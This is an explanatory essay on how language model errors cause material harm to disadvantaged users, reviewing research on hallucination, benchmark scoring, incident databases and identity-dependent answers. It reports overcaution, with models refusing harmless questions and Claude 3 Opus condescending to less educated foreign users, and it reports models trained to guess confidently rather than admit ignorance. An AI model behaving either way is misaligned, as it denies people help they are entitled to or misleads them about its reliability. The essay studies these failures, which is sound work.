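# Language Model Errors and the Harm They Do to Disadvantaged Communities

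## How a wrong answer becomes a material loss

A language model is a computer system trained on a large amount of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do many tools that draft letters, summarise case files or write up medical visits. People ask chatbots about rent, wages, symptoms, immigration papers and welfare benefits, and some of the answers are wrong. Many wrong answers cause no loss, because the reader notices the error or never acts on it. Others cause material harm, meaning that somebody loses money, a home, medical treatment, liberty or a legal entitlement.

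The same error harms some people more than others. People who have little money, schooling or legal security, are in poor health, or are not fluent in the dominant language are less able to notice a wrong answer and have less to fall back on if they follow it. They can lose a lot through ordinary use of a system, even when nobody intends harm.

### Why models make things up

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). On its own, the model samples its reply from that distribution, given the prompt, rather than looking an answer up. Training adjusts the distribution until it resembles the training text, but nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false. "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" contradict each other, yet they are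 nearly the same string of words. Models make more errors on rare facts than on common ones. GPT-3, a model from 2020, often produced a familiar name such as "America" where the right answer was an obscure one, such as the Namibian town of Keetmanshoop.

A hallucination is a fluent statement that a language model has made up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of the problem. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The team asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

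Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model fits itself to a huge body of text. Imagine a test that mixes valid statements half and half with plausible false ones and asks which are which. Any language model can serve as a test-taker, if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of producing errors is at least about twice its failure rate on this test:

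error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Both corrections are small for a question such as a person's birthday, because there is one correct date and 364 incorrect ones, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

Language models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model has no way to tell the right date from the others, so it produces falsehoods even when every sentence in the training text is true. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, for example,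 we should expect false answers to at least a fifth of birthday questions. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) name obituaries and town meeting notes as places where such one-off facts appear. A county's deadline for rent relief, or a clinic's rule on registering patients without papers, looks like the same kind of fact, though this extends their argument and is not one of their findings.

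Developers then train the model further, which removes many errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of the rest largely to scoring. On a test that counts only right answers, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Any guess that might be right therefore raises the expected score, and developers who choose models by such scores end up with models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the 2025 paper give no credit for admitting ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion piece, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and only 26% wrongly, because it declined to answer the other 52%. Ranking the two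 by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is for each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine. The 2026 paper tests this on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions and a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The safeguard cut the wrong answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from about 28% to about 9%, but it also cut the correct ones from 71% to 61%, which would lower the model's leaderboard rank under ordinary scoring. Without the safeguard, once the penalty reached three points, all four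 models scored below zero and so did worse than a program that always replied "I don't know", even though the prompt stated the rule.

These were trivia questions, and Kalai and colleagues also report that hallucination has become much rarer since the early models. Still, the same arithmetic applies to questions people ask about their own lives. The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much it would harm the person asking. Kalai and colleagues concede that the penalty varies with the problem, the application and the user group, and they consider it impractical to build that variation into a benchmark. Someone checking a date for a pub quiz can accept a guess, while someone deciding by Friday whether to appeal a benefit cut may need an answer that is at least 90% likely to be right, and both are likely to be using the same model.

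*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), an article about measuring how reliable users find these systems, describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is still avoidable, because a program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The two positions seem compatible, since Xu's definition of hallucination covers any departure from the right answer, including "I don't know". But that reply can still harm a person who needed the answer.

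Another explanation is that the people who rate replies during training tend to prefer replies that agree with them. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they also tend to prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones. If so, training shapes an answer's tone as well as its truth, and a false answer lacks the hesitation that might have warned the reader.

### Four kinds of error

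Hallucination is the best-known way for an answer to fail, but a person can lose just as much from a reply in which every sentence is true. Four kinds of error matter (the examples are invented):

- False statement: a tenant asks how long she has to answer an eviction notice and reads "30 days", when the law gives her five.
- Omission: a man asks how to claim unemployment pay and gets the correct steps, without the deadline that falls this week.
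- Unwarranted refusal: a mother asks what dose the leaflet for a common children's fever medicine gives, and the whole reply is that she should see a doctor.
- Inconsistency: two neighbours with the same income ask whether they qualify for food assistance, one of them with spelling mistakes, and they get opposite answers.

A refusal counts as an error only when the system could have given a sound answer. Declining to answer when uncertain, or passing the question to a person, is abstention, which is often the best option.

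The theory of Kalai and colleagues fits false statements best. It also explains some inconsistency, since a model that samples three times from a distribution with no clearly most likely answer would be expected to give three different birthdays. It explains little about omissions. Its remedy, more abstention, could lead to more unwarranted refusals if developers apply it clumsily.

### Who loses, and what

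A model's wrong answer can cause a loss to someone who never used the model. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish end users from indirect stakeholders, such as a patient whose physician uses a model to help take clinical notes. The patient never uses the model, but the notes affect the patient's care. Someone who asks a chatbot a question can doubt the reply and ask elsewhere, but a patient, or a tenant whose application a landlord's software has summarised, may not know that a model was involved.

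Language models can also cause harm that isn't material. Researchers call it representational harm when a reply insults an ethnic group or assumes that a doctor is a man. Both kinds of harm can occur together, as when a stereotype biases a loan decision. Researchers can find a stereotype by reading the output, but to find a material loss they have to trace what a person did after receiving it.

The standard lists of harms cover this subject under two separate headings. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sets out 21 risks in six areas, with weaker performance for some social groups listed under discrimination and material harm from false information under misinformation. The 2022 version by Weidinger and colleagues keeps that division. Its examples of harm from misinformation include a wrong medical dose and bad legal advice that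 leads someone to commit a crime unwittingly. The discrimination section uses the example of Javanese, which has more than 80 million speakers but for which nobody had made a systematic effort to build labelled training data.

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and identifies five types of harm, two of which bear on material loss. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised people in areas such as housing, work and health care, and it includes economic loss. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one group than for another, which can mean extra labour for the group it serves less well, or the loss of a service or benefit. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) lists "quality and reliability" separately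 from bias.

A benefits chatbot that makes more mistakes in Javanese than in English belongs under several of these headings at once. Shelby and colleagues expect such overlaps and warn against treating their types as mutually exclusive. The risk is that a team working on misinformation reports one average error rate, a team working on fairness searches for stereotypes, and neither checks which users lost a flat because of a wrong answer.

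### From error to loss

An error has to pass through several steps before anyone loses anything. Somebody has to miss it, somebody has to act on it, and the action has to cost something. The expected loss per question is a product:

expected loss = error rate × chance that nobody catches the error × chance that someone then acts on it × loss if they do

Take two groups of people who put questions to the same chatbot. All the numbers are invented.

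| | Group A | Group B | B as a multiple of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an error | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Errors that nobody catches | 40% | 80% | 2 |
| Uncaught errors that someone acts on | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |
| Loss when someone acts | $100 | $600 | 6 |
| Expected loss per question | $2.00 | $50.40 | 25.2 |

Group B's error rate is one and a half times as high as group A's, but its expected loss is 25 times as high. No single row of the table shows so large a gap, but the differences multiply. If the developer made the chatbot as accurate for group B as for group A, group B's loss would fall by a third, to $33.60, which is still almost 17 times group A's. Helping group B catch as many errors as group A does would instead reduce the loss to $25.20. A quick way of reversing bad outcomes, so that a mistake costs $100 rather than $600, would alone reduce it to $8.40. Benchmarks measure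 only the error rate, usually as one average for everybody.

The multiplication is exact only if each figure describes the cases left after the previous step. An analyst who takes the error rate from a benchmark, the catch rate from an office experiment and the loss from court files could be far off, because the errors that people find hardest to spot may also cause the largest losses. A human reviewer reduces the loss only through the errors they actually catch.

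The steps also differ by type of error. When a reply acts by omission, as with the man who never learned of the deadline, the person misses out because nothing in the reply could have alerted him. A refusal is obvious at once, so the harm it does depends on whether the person has anyone else to ask. Dollar amounts understate the difference between the groups, since losing $600 may be an annoyance to one household and the month's rent to another.

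### What collections of incidents record

Public databases of AI incidents offer some evidence on who gets hurt. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, took 499 incidents from two such databases and coded by hand the harm, who was harmed and the failure behind it. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not been using the system. The most common failure was malicious use, with 198 incidents, many involving deepfakes (fabricated images, video or voices of real people). Hallucination was involved in 56 incidents and was the failure most often associated with harm to users. The researchers recorded loss of benefits or entitlements once and financial loss 52 times, but the financial loss most often came from malicious use, typically a scam.

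In nearly all the cases where hallucination coincided with harm to civil rights, someone had submitted material invented by a model to a court. Li and colleagues recorded two failures in these cases, the model's fabrication and the user's failure to check it, and judged that the harm required both.

An earlier study, by Velázquez and colleagues in 2024, found the opposite. Of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, the vast majority harmed the person dealing directly with the system, mostly without malice. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the nature of generative AI. That may well be right, but the earlier study also used language models to classify the incidents, so some of the difference could come from the method.

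Neither total is much help in estimating how common losses from ordinary errors are. Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, which leaves out harm that builds up slowly. Sensational cases such as deepfakes get reported, while people who use AI at work without permission have reason to hide it. When a report did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, the coders assumed the worst case, so not all the recorded harms are confirmed losses.

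A wrong answer about benefits enters such a database only if the person affected notices the loss, traces it to a model and gets somebody to write it up. A woman who never heard of a supplement she was entitled to cannot report that she missed it. So one case of lost benefits in 499 is very weak evidence that such cases are rare. It also cannot show how they are divided between rich and poor, because the coding scheme separates users from bystanders and individuals from organisations but has no field for income, language or legal status.

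## Four views of what the problem is

Incident records are too sparse to show which step between an error and a loss matters most, and the people who study the subject disagree. Some think the products are defective and should not have been released, while others think they work for most people but fail a minority. Many doctors worry more about patients who have no help at all. Lawyers and policy scholars tend to focus on what an agency or company does after it makes a mistake. Several of the writers below support more than one of these views, but the views lead to different decisions about what to fix first.

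### Errors are defects

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that most debate about the ethics of AI skips an earlier question, which is whether the system works at all. It opens with the story of Brian Russell, who filed for bankruptcy after Michigan's MiDAS software falsely flagged him for unemployment benefit fraud. The state took two years to clear him. His was one of more than 20,000 cases that the software wrongly flagged.

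MiDAS was not a language model, and neither were most of the systems they studied. They began with a public list of more than 800 incidents and narrowed it to 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a product sold as AI or as "data-driven" did harm because it failed. They sort the failures into four groups:

- Impossible tasks, such as inferring from a face whether someone is a criminal.
- Engineering failures, meaning mistakes in design or construction, or missing safety features.
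- Failures after release, when a system meets conditions or users that its makers did not plan for.
- Communication failures, when a seller overstates what the product can do.

On this view, critics of AI often assume, as its sellers do, that it works. Auditors of hiring software, for example, usually check whether it selects applicants from protected groups at no less than 80% of the rate for other applicants. They rarely check whether its scores predict who will do the job well. A program that chose applicants at random would, on average, pass such an audit.

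Raji and colleagues argue that a product that doesn't work should not be on the market, because it has no benefits to weigh against its harms. They also think existing law is easier to use when the complaint is that a product doesn't work. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Under product liability law, an injured person can sue without having bought or used the product, which would matter to a tenant misdescribed by a landlord's software. As of 2022, however, no case over defective software had ended in a product liability verdict. Raji and colleagues also recommend audits, certification and stricter purchasing rules, all of which have precedents in industries such as aviation and medicine.

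They concede that "working" is hard to define. A product can match its seller's specification and still not solve the buyer's problem. The word is even harder to define for general-purpose chatbots, because a company that promises help with almost anything has not set a standard for advice on eviction.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, try to supply such standards. The Princeton team, which includes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, studies agents: language models that take actions, such as issuing a refund or changing a booking. From aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries they take four properties of a reliable system:

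- Consistency: it gives the same result when the same task comes up again.
- Robustness: it copes with rewordings, changed formats and technical faults.
- Predictability: its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- Safety: its failures do limited damage.

Their measure of consistency shows what an average success rate leaves out. Someone runs each task several times, and p is the share of runs that succeed:

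outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. One always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the others, so p is either 1 or 0 for each task and the agent scores a perfect 1. The other has a 60% chance on every task, so it scores (0.2)², or 0.04. A benchmark that reports only average success would rank them equal. But staff can learn which requests to handle themselves when they use the first agent, while with the second they cannot tell which customer will get the wrong decision.

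Better models will not necessarily become reliable without special effort. Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability in their tests. They accept that accuracy guarantees reliability only in a model that never errs. Such a model would also be perfectly fair, they note, since no group could have a higher error rate than another.

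On this view, losses will fall when developers test for the right properties and fix the problems they find. Rabanser and colleagues want evaluators to repeat tasks, reword instructions and deliberately break parts of the environment. They want organisations to set minimum scores for release, with higher minimums for agents that act alone. They think moderate reliability may be enough where a person approves each output, because that person acts as a "reliability backstop". They also warn that good scores could serve as an excuse for releasing a system too early.

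However, their scores average over tasks and don't separate users. An agent that failed every request in Javanese would have p = 0 on each of those requests and would count as perfectly consistent.

### The distribution of errors is the problem

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that the benefits and risks of language technology do not go to the same people. The title refers to their best-known claim, that a language model strings words together without any reference to meaning. Their argument about who gets hurt is based on where the training text comes from and doesn't depend on that claim.

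Bender and colleagues describe a series of steps that each leave out some people's words, so collecting more text in the same way repeats the omissions. Internet users are younger than the general population and more often live in rich countries. Harassment drives some of them off the large platforms. Software that collects pages by following links tends to miss sites that few others link to, such as the blogs where some older people discuss age discrimination. Filters then discard more pages. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, an early model, from pages linked on the forum Reddit, whose US users in 2016 were 67% men and 64% aged 18 to 29. The makers of another data set dropped every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them about sex, and so probably lost many pages by gay and transgender writers.

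Later stages of training can narrow the range further. Ziems and colleagues describe OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that gathered conversations and ratings for training chatbots. It covered 35 languages, but 89% of the contributors identified as male and their median age was 26.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a paper by three Google researchers, explains why progress in language models might not benefit some people. During training, each passage of text slightly adjusts the model's internal settings. According to the paper, the expected adjustment towards a fact is proportional to how often that fact appears. Common facts are therefore reinforced steadily, while later updates tend to overwrite rare ones. Models also split words from less common languages into more fragments, which makes those words harder to learn. When generating text,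 many systems discard the least likely next words, which may include the right answer to an obscure question. In law, for example, local statutes and the procedures of lower courts decide many evictions, but Badhe and colleagues report that models that do well on bar exam questions often invent answers about these rules.

The same survey cites evidence that larger models retain more rare knowledge than smaller ones. Making models larger may therefore help everybody, though it may help some people much later than others.

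An average can hide this delay. In an invented example, a chatbot gives wrong answers to 4% of questions from the 95% of its users who write standard English, and to 30% of questions from everyone else. If all users ask equally often, its overall error rate is 5.3%. The developer then halves the errors for the majority and changes nothing for the minority. The overall rate falls by more than a third, to 3.4%, but the minority's rate is still 30%, which is now 15 times the majority's rate instead of 7.5 times.

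Poor service also makes people put in extra effort, which error rates don't measure. Shelby and colleagues cite a study in which speech recognition software got about 35 words in 100 wrong for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Some people respond by changing how they talk. If an employer uses such software to assess video applications, poor recognition can keep an applicant from getting a job.

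Fluent wording can hide mistakes in translations too, because someone who cannot read the original can't check the translation against it. Bender and colleagues recount the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

If this account is right, gaps between groups will persist while average scores improve. Badhe and colleagues want evaluators to break down test results by dialect, population group and how rare the facts are, and to report the worst group's result. Bender and colleagues would go further and change what developers build, recommending that they collect no more text than they can document and consult the people whom errors could hurt before committing to a design. They also suggest a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why.

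Bender and colleagues consider the objection that this kind of restraint could deprive the same groups of something useful. Advances in language models have improved speech recognition, and automatic captions help deaf people. They answer that researchers can improve captions in other ways, and that if large models do prove necessary, policy could preserve this use while limiting harmful ones. They add that automatic captions are not good enough to replace human captioners and sign language interpreters. This point is stronger for people who might lose a captioner than for people who never had one.

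### Lack of help is the larger harm

More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT a health question every day, according to OpenAI figures from January 2026 reported in Axios' *The era of Doctor AI is already here* (2026). Several prominent physicians think this is, on the whole, good news. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, published a New York Times essay that month headlined "Stop worrying and let AI help save your life", which Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) discusses along with his book on the subject. He compares AI with the care people can actually get, and considers its advice much better than nothing for the millions who struggle to see a doctor. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School has said that even the trainee doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital, in one of the world's medical capitals, cannot find a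 primary care physician.

Adam Rodman directs AI programmes at a teaching hospital's research centre in Boston. In *Take It From a Doctor* (2026), he describes patients who arrive with lists of possible diagnoses and suggested tests from a chatbot. He tells readers that taking medical advice from AI is all right, but thinks it works best before or after an appointment rather than in place of one.

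Lawyers make a similar case. US Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in his 2023 report on the federal courts that AI tools can help people who cannot afford a lawyer find court forms, fill them in and learn where to take them. *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (Chien and Kim, 2024) sets out 100 uses of AI that might narrow the gap between the legal help poor people need and what they get.

Their reasoning changes what counts as a loss:

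benefit of a tool = expected loss without it − expected loss with it

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 tenants make a serious legal mistake when they face eviction alone, 25 do with a chatbot, and five do with a lawyer. Someone who compares the chatbot with a lawyer sees five times as many mistakes and may want to restrict the chatbot. But a restriction would raise the number of mistakes from 25 to 60 for every 100 tenants who were never going to have a lawyer.

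On this view, unwarranted refusals also harm people. They may protect the developer from blame, but they don't help a parent who cannot get a medical appointment. Badhe and colleagues, whose main concern is unequal error, report that some safety training makes models refuse harmless questions because the questions are obscure. Regulators are more likely to hear about a person who took a wrong dose than about one who got no advice.

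Advocates of AI in medicine disagree about how far to go. The oncologist and ethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI already equals or exceeds physicians on several core tasks. They think it may soon give better care alone than doctors do with or without its help. If they are right, requiring a doctor to approve every answer would make care scarcer and worse. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, bases his caution on medicine's decades of work on improving quality, which has traditionally examined the outcomes of care as well as its processes. Wachter is also more cautious than his headline suggests. Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026) quotes him calling AI in health care "the greatest experiment in the history of medicine".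 He praises software that writes up doctors' notes as a sign that hospitals have learned not to go "too far too fast".

Kohane gives an example that complicates his own view in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025). A researcher gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, the case of a short boy with low growth hormone and no clear cause. The model recommended treatment when asked to assess the case as a children's hormone specialist, but produced a scientific rationale for refusing to pay when asked to assess it as an insurance representative. Access to a capable model helps the boy's family only if someone has set it up to serve them.

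People who hold this view expect those with the least access to gain the most. They recommend wide release, fewer refusals and comparing models with the alternatives people really have. The weak point of this view is how it chooses the alternative. If a welfare office replaces its caseworkers with a chatbot, the fair comparison is with the caseworkers. The argument also doesn't apply to someone like Brian Russell, who had not asked MiDAS for anything.

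### Institutions turn errors into losses

One group of legal scholars cares most about whether a person can reach a human being, contest the decision and recover the loss. If a Michigan official had corrected the charge against Russell within a week, the same software error might have done him very little harm.

Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), written before today's language models existed, makes the classic argument that automation undermines due process. In US law, due process generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away something such as a welfare benefit. Citron argues that a notice cannot explain a decision if the software kept no record of the rules it applied, and that officials at a hearing tend to trust the computer. Programmers also change policy by accident when they translate it into code, and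 the public gets no chance to comment as it would on an ordinary change of rules. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

Citron wanted agencies to keep an audit trail showing the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted hearing officers to learn about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, and to explain in writing how much they relied on the software. Raji and colleagues, citing her work, add that a broken system makes a due process claim easier to win because the agency cannot say that its decision had a sound basis.

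Many governments have responded to such concerns by requiring a person to oversee the software. Ben Green examined 41 of these policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies require. The requirement therefore makes faulty systems look safe, he argued, and lets agencies and vendors pass the blame to frontline staff. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm before adopting it, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. His conclusion about human checking contradicts the assumption of Rabanser and colleagues that a human reviewer can make up for moderate reliability.

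Wachter told Health Populi that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has raised a related doubt about doctors. She asks whether it is fair that the patient sues the physician when the software goes wrong, if the physician has seen it give the right answer 20 times in a row.

Language models make it harder to say who is responsible for an error. Badhe and colleagues describe an "accountability vacuum" in which the developer can say the model worked as designed, by producing probable text, while the user had no way to check an obscure fact. Due process also binds governments but generally not private companies. A claimant whom a state agency misjudges can demand a hearing, but a tenant who gets the wrong deadline from a commercial chatbot cannot.

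If these scholars are right, equally accurate systems will do very different amounts of damage depending on how quickly people can reverse a decision. But appeals take time, confidence and paperwork, which disadvantaged people often lack. Appeals also do little about omissions, which often leave no decision to challenge.

### Where the views agree

None of these writers treats a high average score as enough reason to rely on a system for serious decisions. Most would ask for stronger evidence as the software acts more independently, though Emanuel and Khosla might say that such evidence will soon exist in medicine. The proposals are largely compatible. For example, a state could test a benefits chatbot thoroughly, publish its error rate in each language, keep it running at night when offices are closed, and reopen any claim that someone lost by following its advice.

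The four views conflict when money is short or the evidence is incomplete. For example, a legal aid charity might find that its chatbot makes twice as many mistakes in Spanish as in English. Raji and colleagues' argument supports withdrawing the chatbot until it passes a proper test. Bender and colleagues would probably object to keeping only the English version, since Spanish speakers would get nothing while others benefited. An advocate of wider access would keep both versions if Spanish speakers still did better with the chatbot than without it. Under Citron's approach, the charity might spend the repair budget on a lawyer who can reopen cases.

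Part of this choice is moral. Evidence cannot decide how many people must gain before it is acceptable that a few lose their homes. But much of the disagreement comes down to six questions about facts:

- Do models make more errors for some groups, and do the gaps last? Researchers can put the same question in different dialects, languages and levels of schooling, and repeat the test on newer models. If gaps close as averages improve, the case for treating distribution as a separate problem weakens.
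- What do the errors cost, in missed deadlines, untreated illness or false entries in a file?
- Is imperfect help better than the help people have now? The useful trials compare people who have a chatbot with similar people who rely on a search engine, a relative or nobody. A comparison with a good lawyer or doctor answers a different question.
- Can engineering protect the people served worst? A fix that raises the average may leave them where they were, or even make their results worse, so researchers need to measure the worst-served group before and after.
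- Does human review work? Experimenters can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch most of them, Green's objection loses much of its force, and if they miss most, a "backstop" is a poor reason to release an unreliable system.
- Who pays? Court rulings, contracts and compensation records show whether the loss ends up with the developer, the organisation that used the system, the professional who signed the form or the person who got the wrong answer.

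## Do models make more errors for some users than for others?

A model can give two people different answers because they ask in different languages, or because something in the conversation hints at who they are. Researchers have measured the gaps between languages many times, including on fairly recent models. There is less evidence on identity, and it comes mostly from older or smaller models.

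### A biography before the question

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether models' answers changed when a question came after a short biography in which an imaginary user introduced themselves. They used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They asked every question both with and without a biography, and recorded whether the model picked the right answer, a wrong one or none. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 8B, which is far smaller than the other two.

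One user, Jimmy, is from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and whittles wood. Another, Alexei, is from a Russian village and writes "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" Their educated counterparts are a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate and an Indian astrophysicist whose English is imperfect.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers than when given no biography. On SciQ, the drops were significant for Claude and, more weakly, for Llama 3, but not for GPT-4. The models were least accurate for the user who was both less educated and a non-native speaker.

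Jimmy and the neuroscientist differ in much more than schooling, so the researchers also wrote two pairs of biographies, one for the United States and one for Iran, changing only the education within each pair.

| Correct answers (%) | No biography | US, educated | US, less educated | Iran, educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
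| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Claude did far worse on science questions when the user's biography described a less educated Iranian than it did for any other user. The share of questions it didn't answer correctly was 30.7%, compared with 8.3% for a less educated American and 4.4% with no biography.

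GPT-4 shows no such pattern, and none of its scores in the table differs significantly from its score without a biography. However, it scored two to three points lower on SciQ in a further test, which used biographies of six less educated users from the United States, Iran and China. GPT-4 may therefore have had a small bias that appeared only with some biographies.

Llama 3's results are harder to interpret. Its SciQ score fell sharply with any biography, and fell more with the educated American's than with the less educated American's. On TruthfulQA, most biographies raised its score. It seems more likely that the extra text distracted this small model than that the model treated people differently by education.

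Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from users who were both foreign and less educated, compared with 3.61% when it was given no biography. Neither trait had this effect alone, since the rate was 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not refuse any group more often than they did with no biography. Refusals count as failures in the accuracy scores, so part of Claude's drop in accuracy came from refusals rather than wrong answers.

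Claude withheld some useful information. It would not tell a less educated foreign user on what day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, though it answered correctly for other users. In another reply, it said the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers read the refusals and judged 43.74% of those to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% of those to educated users.

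A few of the replies suggest that Claude mistook the biography for a role it should play. When asked about investing, it answered as if it lived in the village: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The prompt contained only the biography followed by the question, which probably made this mistake more likely than in an ordinary chat. The user is no better off if the cause is role confusion rather than prejudice about villagers, but a developer would fix the two differently.

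Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results, and that people seldom use chatbots this way. They tested only English questions and a handful of countries. *Study*, an article from the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, reports significant drops for all three models on both question sets, but the paper's own results are more mixed, especially for GPT-4. The models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on current ones. The experiment therefore shows that a leading 2024 model could fail one kind of user badly while serving others well, but leaves open whether today's models do the same.

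### Real conversations before the question

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, avoided caricature by using real people's words. They took 8,011 conversations between various chatbots and 1,396 people, who had also given their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. The researchers pasted each whole conversation in front of a new question, which was always worded the same way, so that the question looked like the same person's next message.

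The new questions were about matters that affect people's lives, such as whether to see a doctor about a headache that has lasted two days, whether a landlord in Seattle can raise the rent without notice, whether the user qualifies for a benefit given their circumstances, and what starting salary to ask for. Another set covered politically charged facts, such as whether climate change makes extreme weather more common. Except on salaries, the model had to answer "yes" or "no", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each answer. They then checked whether that probability varied with the identity of the person in the earlier conversation.

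Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, two models that are free to download, often gave different answers to different groups of users. Llama 3 responded differently to Black and white users on a little under half of 102 medical questions. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for a benefit, although eligibility never depended on gender. Both also suggested lower salaries to most non-white users than to white users, and to older users than to younger ones.

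The study measured whether answers were consistent across users, not whether they were correct. If men get the answer "yes, you qualify" more often than women, women may be wrongly told that they don't qualify, or men wrongly told that they do, and the results don't show which. The same limit applies to the legal questions, which the researchers scored by whether the answer favoured the user against the employer, landlord or police. Qwen3 gave Black users more favourable answers than it gave white users, but a favourable answer can be wrong, and a tenant who wrongly believes that a rent increase is illegal could lose her flat by acting on that belief.

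The differences also did not always go against the disadvantaged group. For the same symptoms, both models were more likely to advise most non-white users to see a doctor, and less likely to advise older people to do so. On legal questions, the two models tended to lean in opposite directions, so who gets the less favourable answer depends partly on which model an organisation uses.

With thousands of conversations behind each question, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the effects matters too. Averaged over a set of questions, the shifts for gender and ethnicity were mostly around 0.1 or less in log-odds. A shift of 0.1 turns a 50% chance of "yes" into about 52.5%. The largest average difference in salary was just over $400.

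For each symptom, Kearney and colleagues picked the duration and phrasing that left the model most uncertain, and they picked the city for each legal question in the same way. A model's answer is less likely to change when the model is almost certain, so this choice makes effects easier to find and probably overstates how common they are in everyday questions. They did not select the benefit and salary questions this way. Some participants may also have stated their identity during the conversation, so the claim in the paper's title about "the way you talk" is stronger than the study's design can support.

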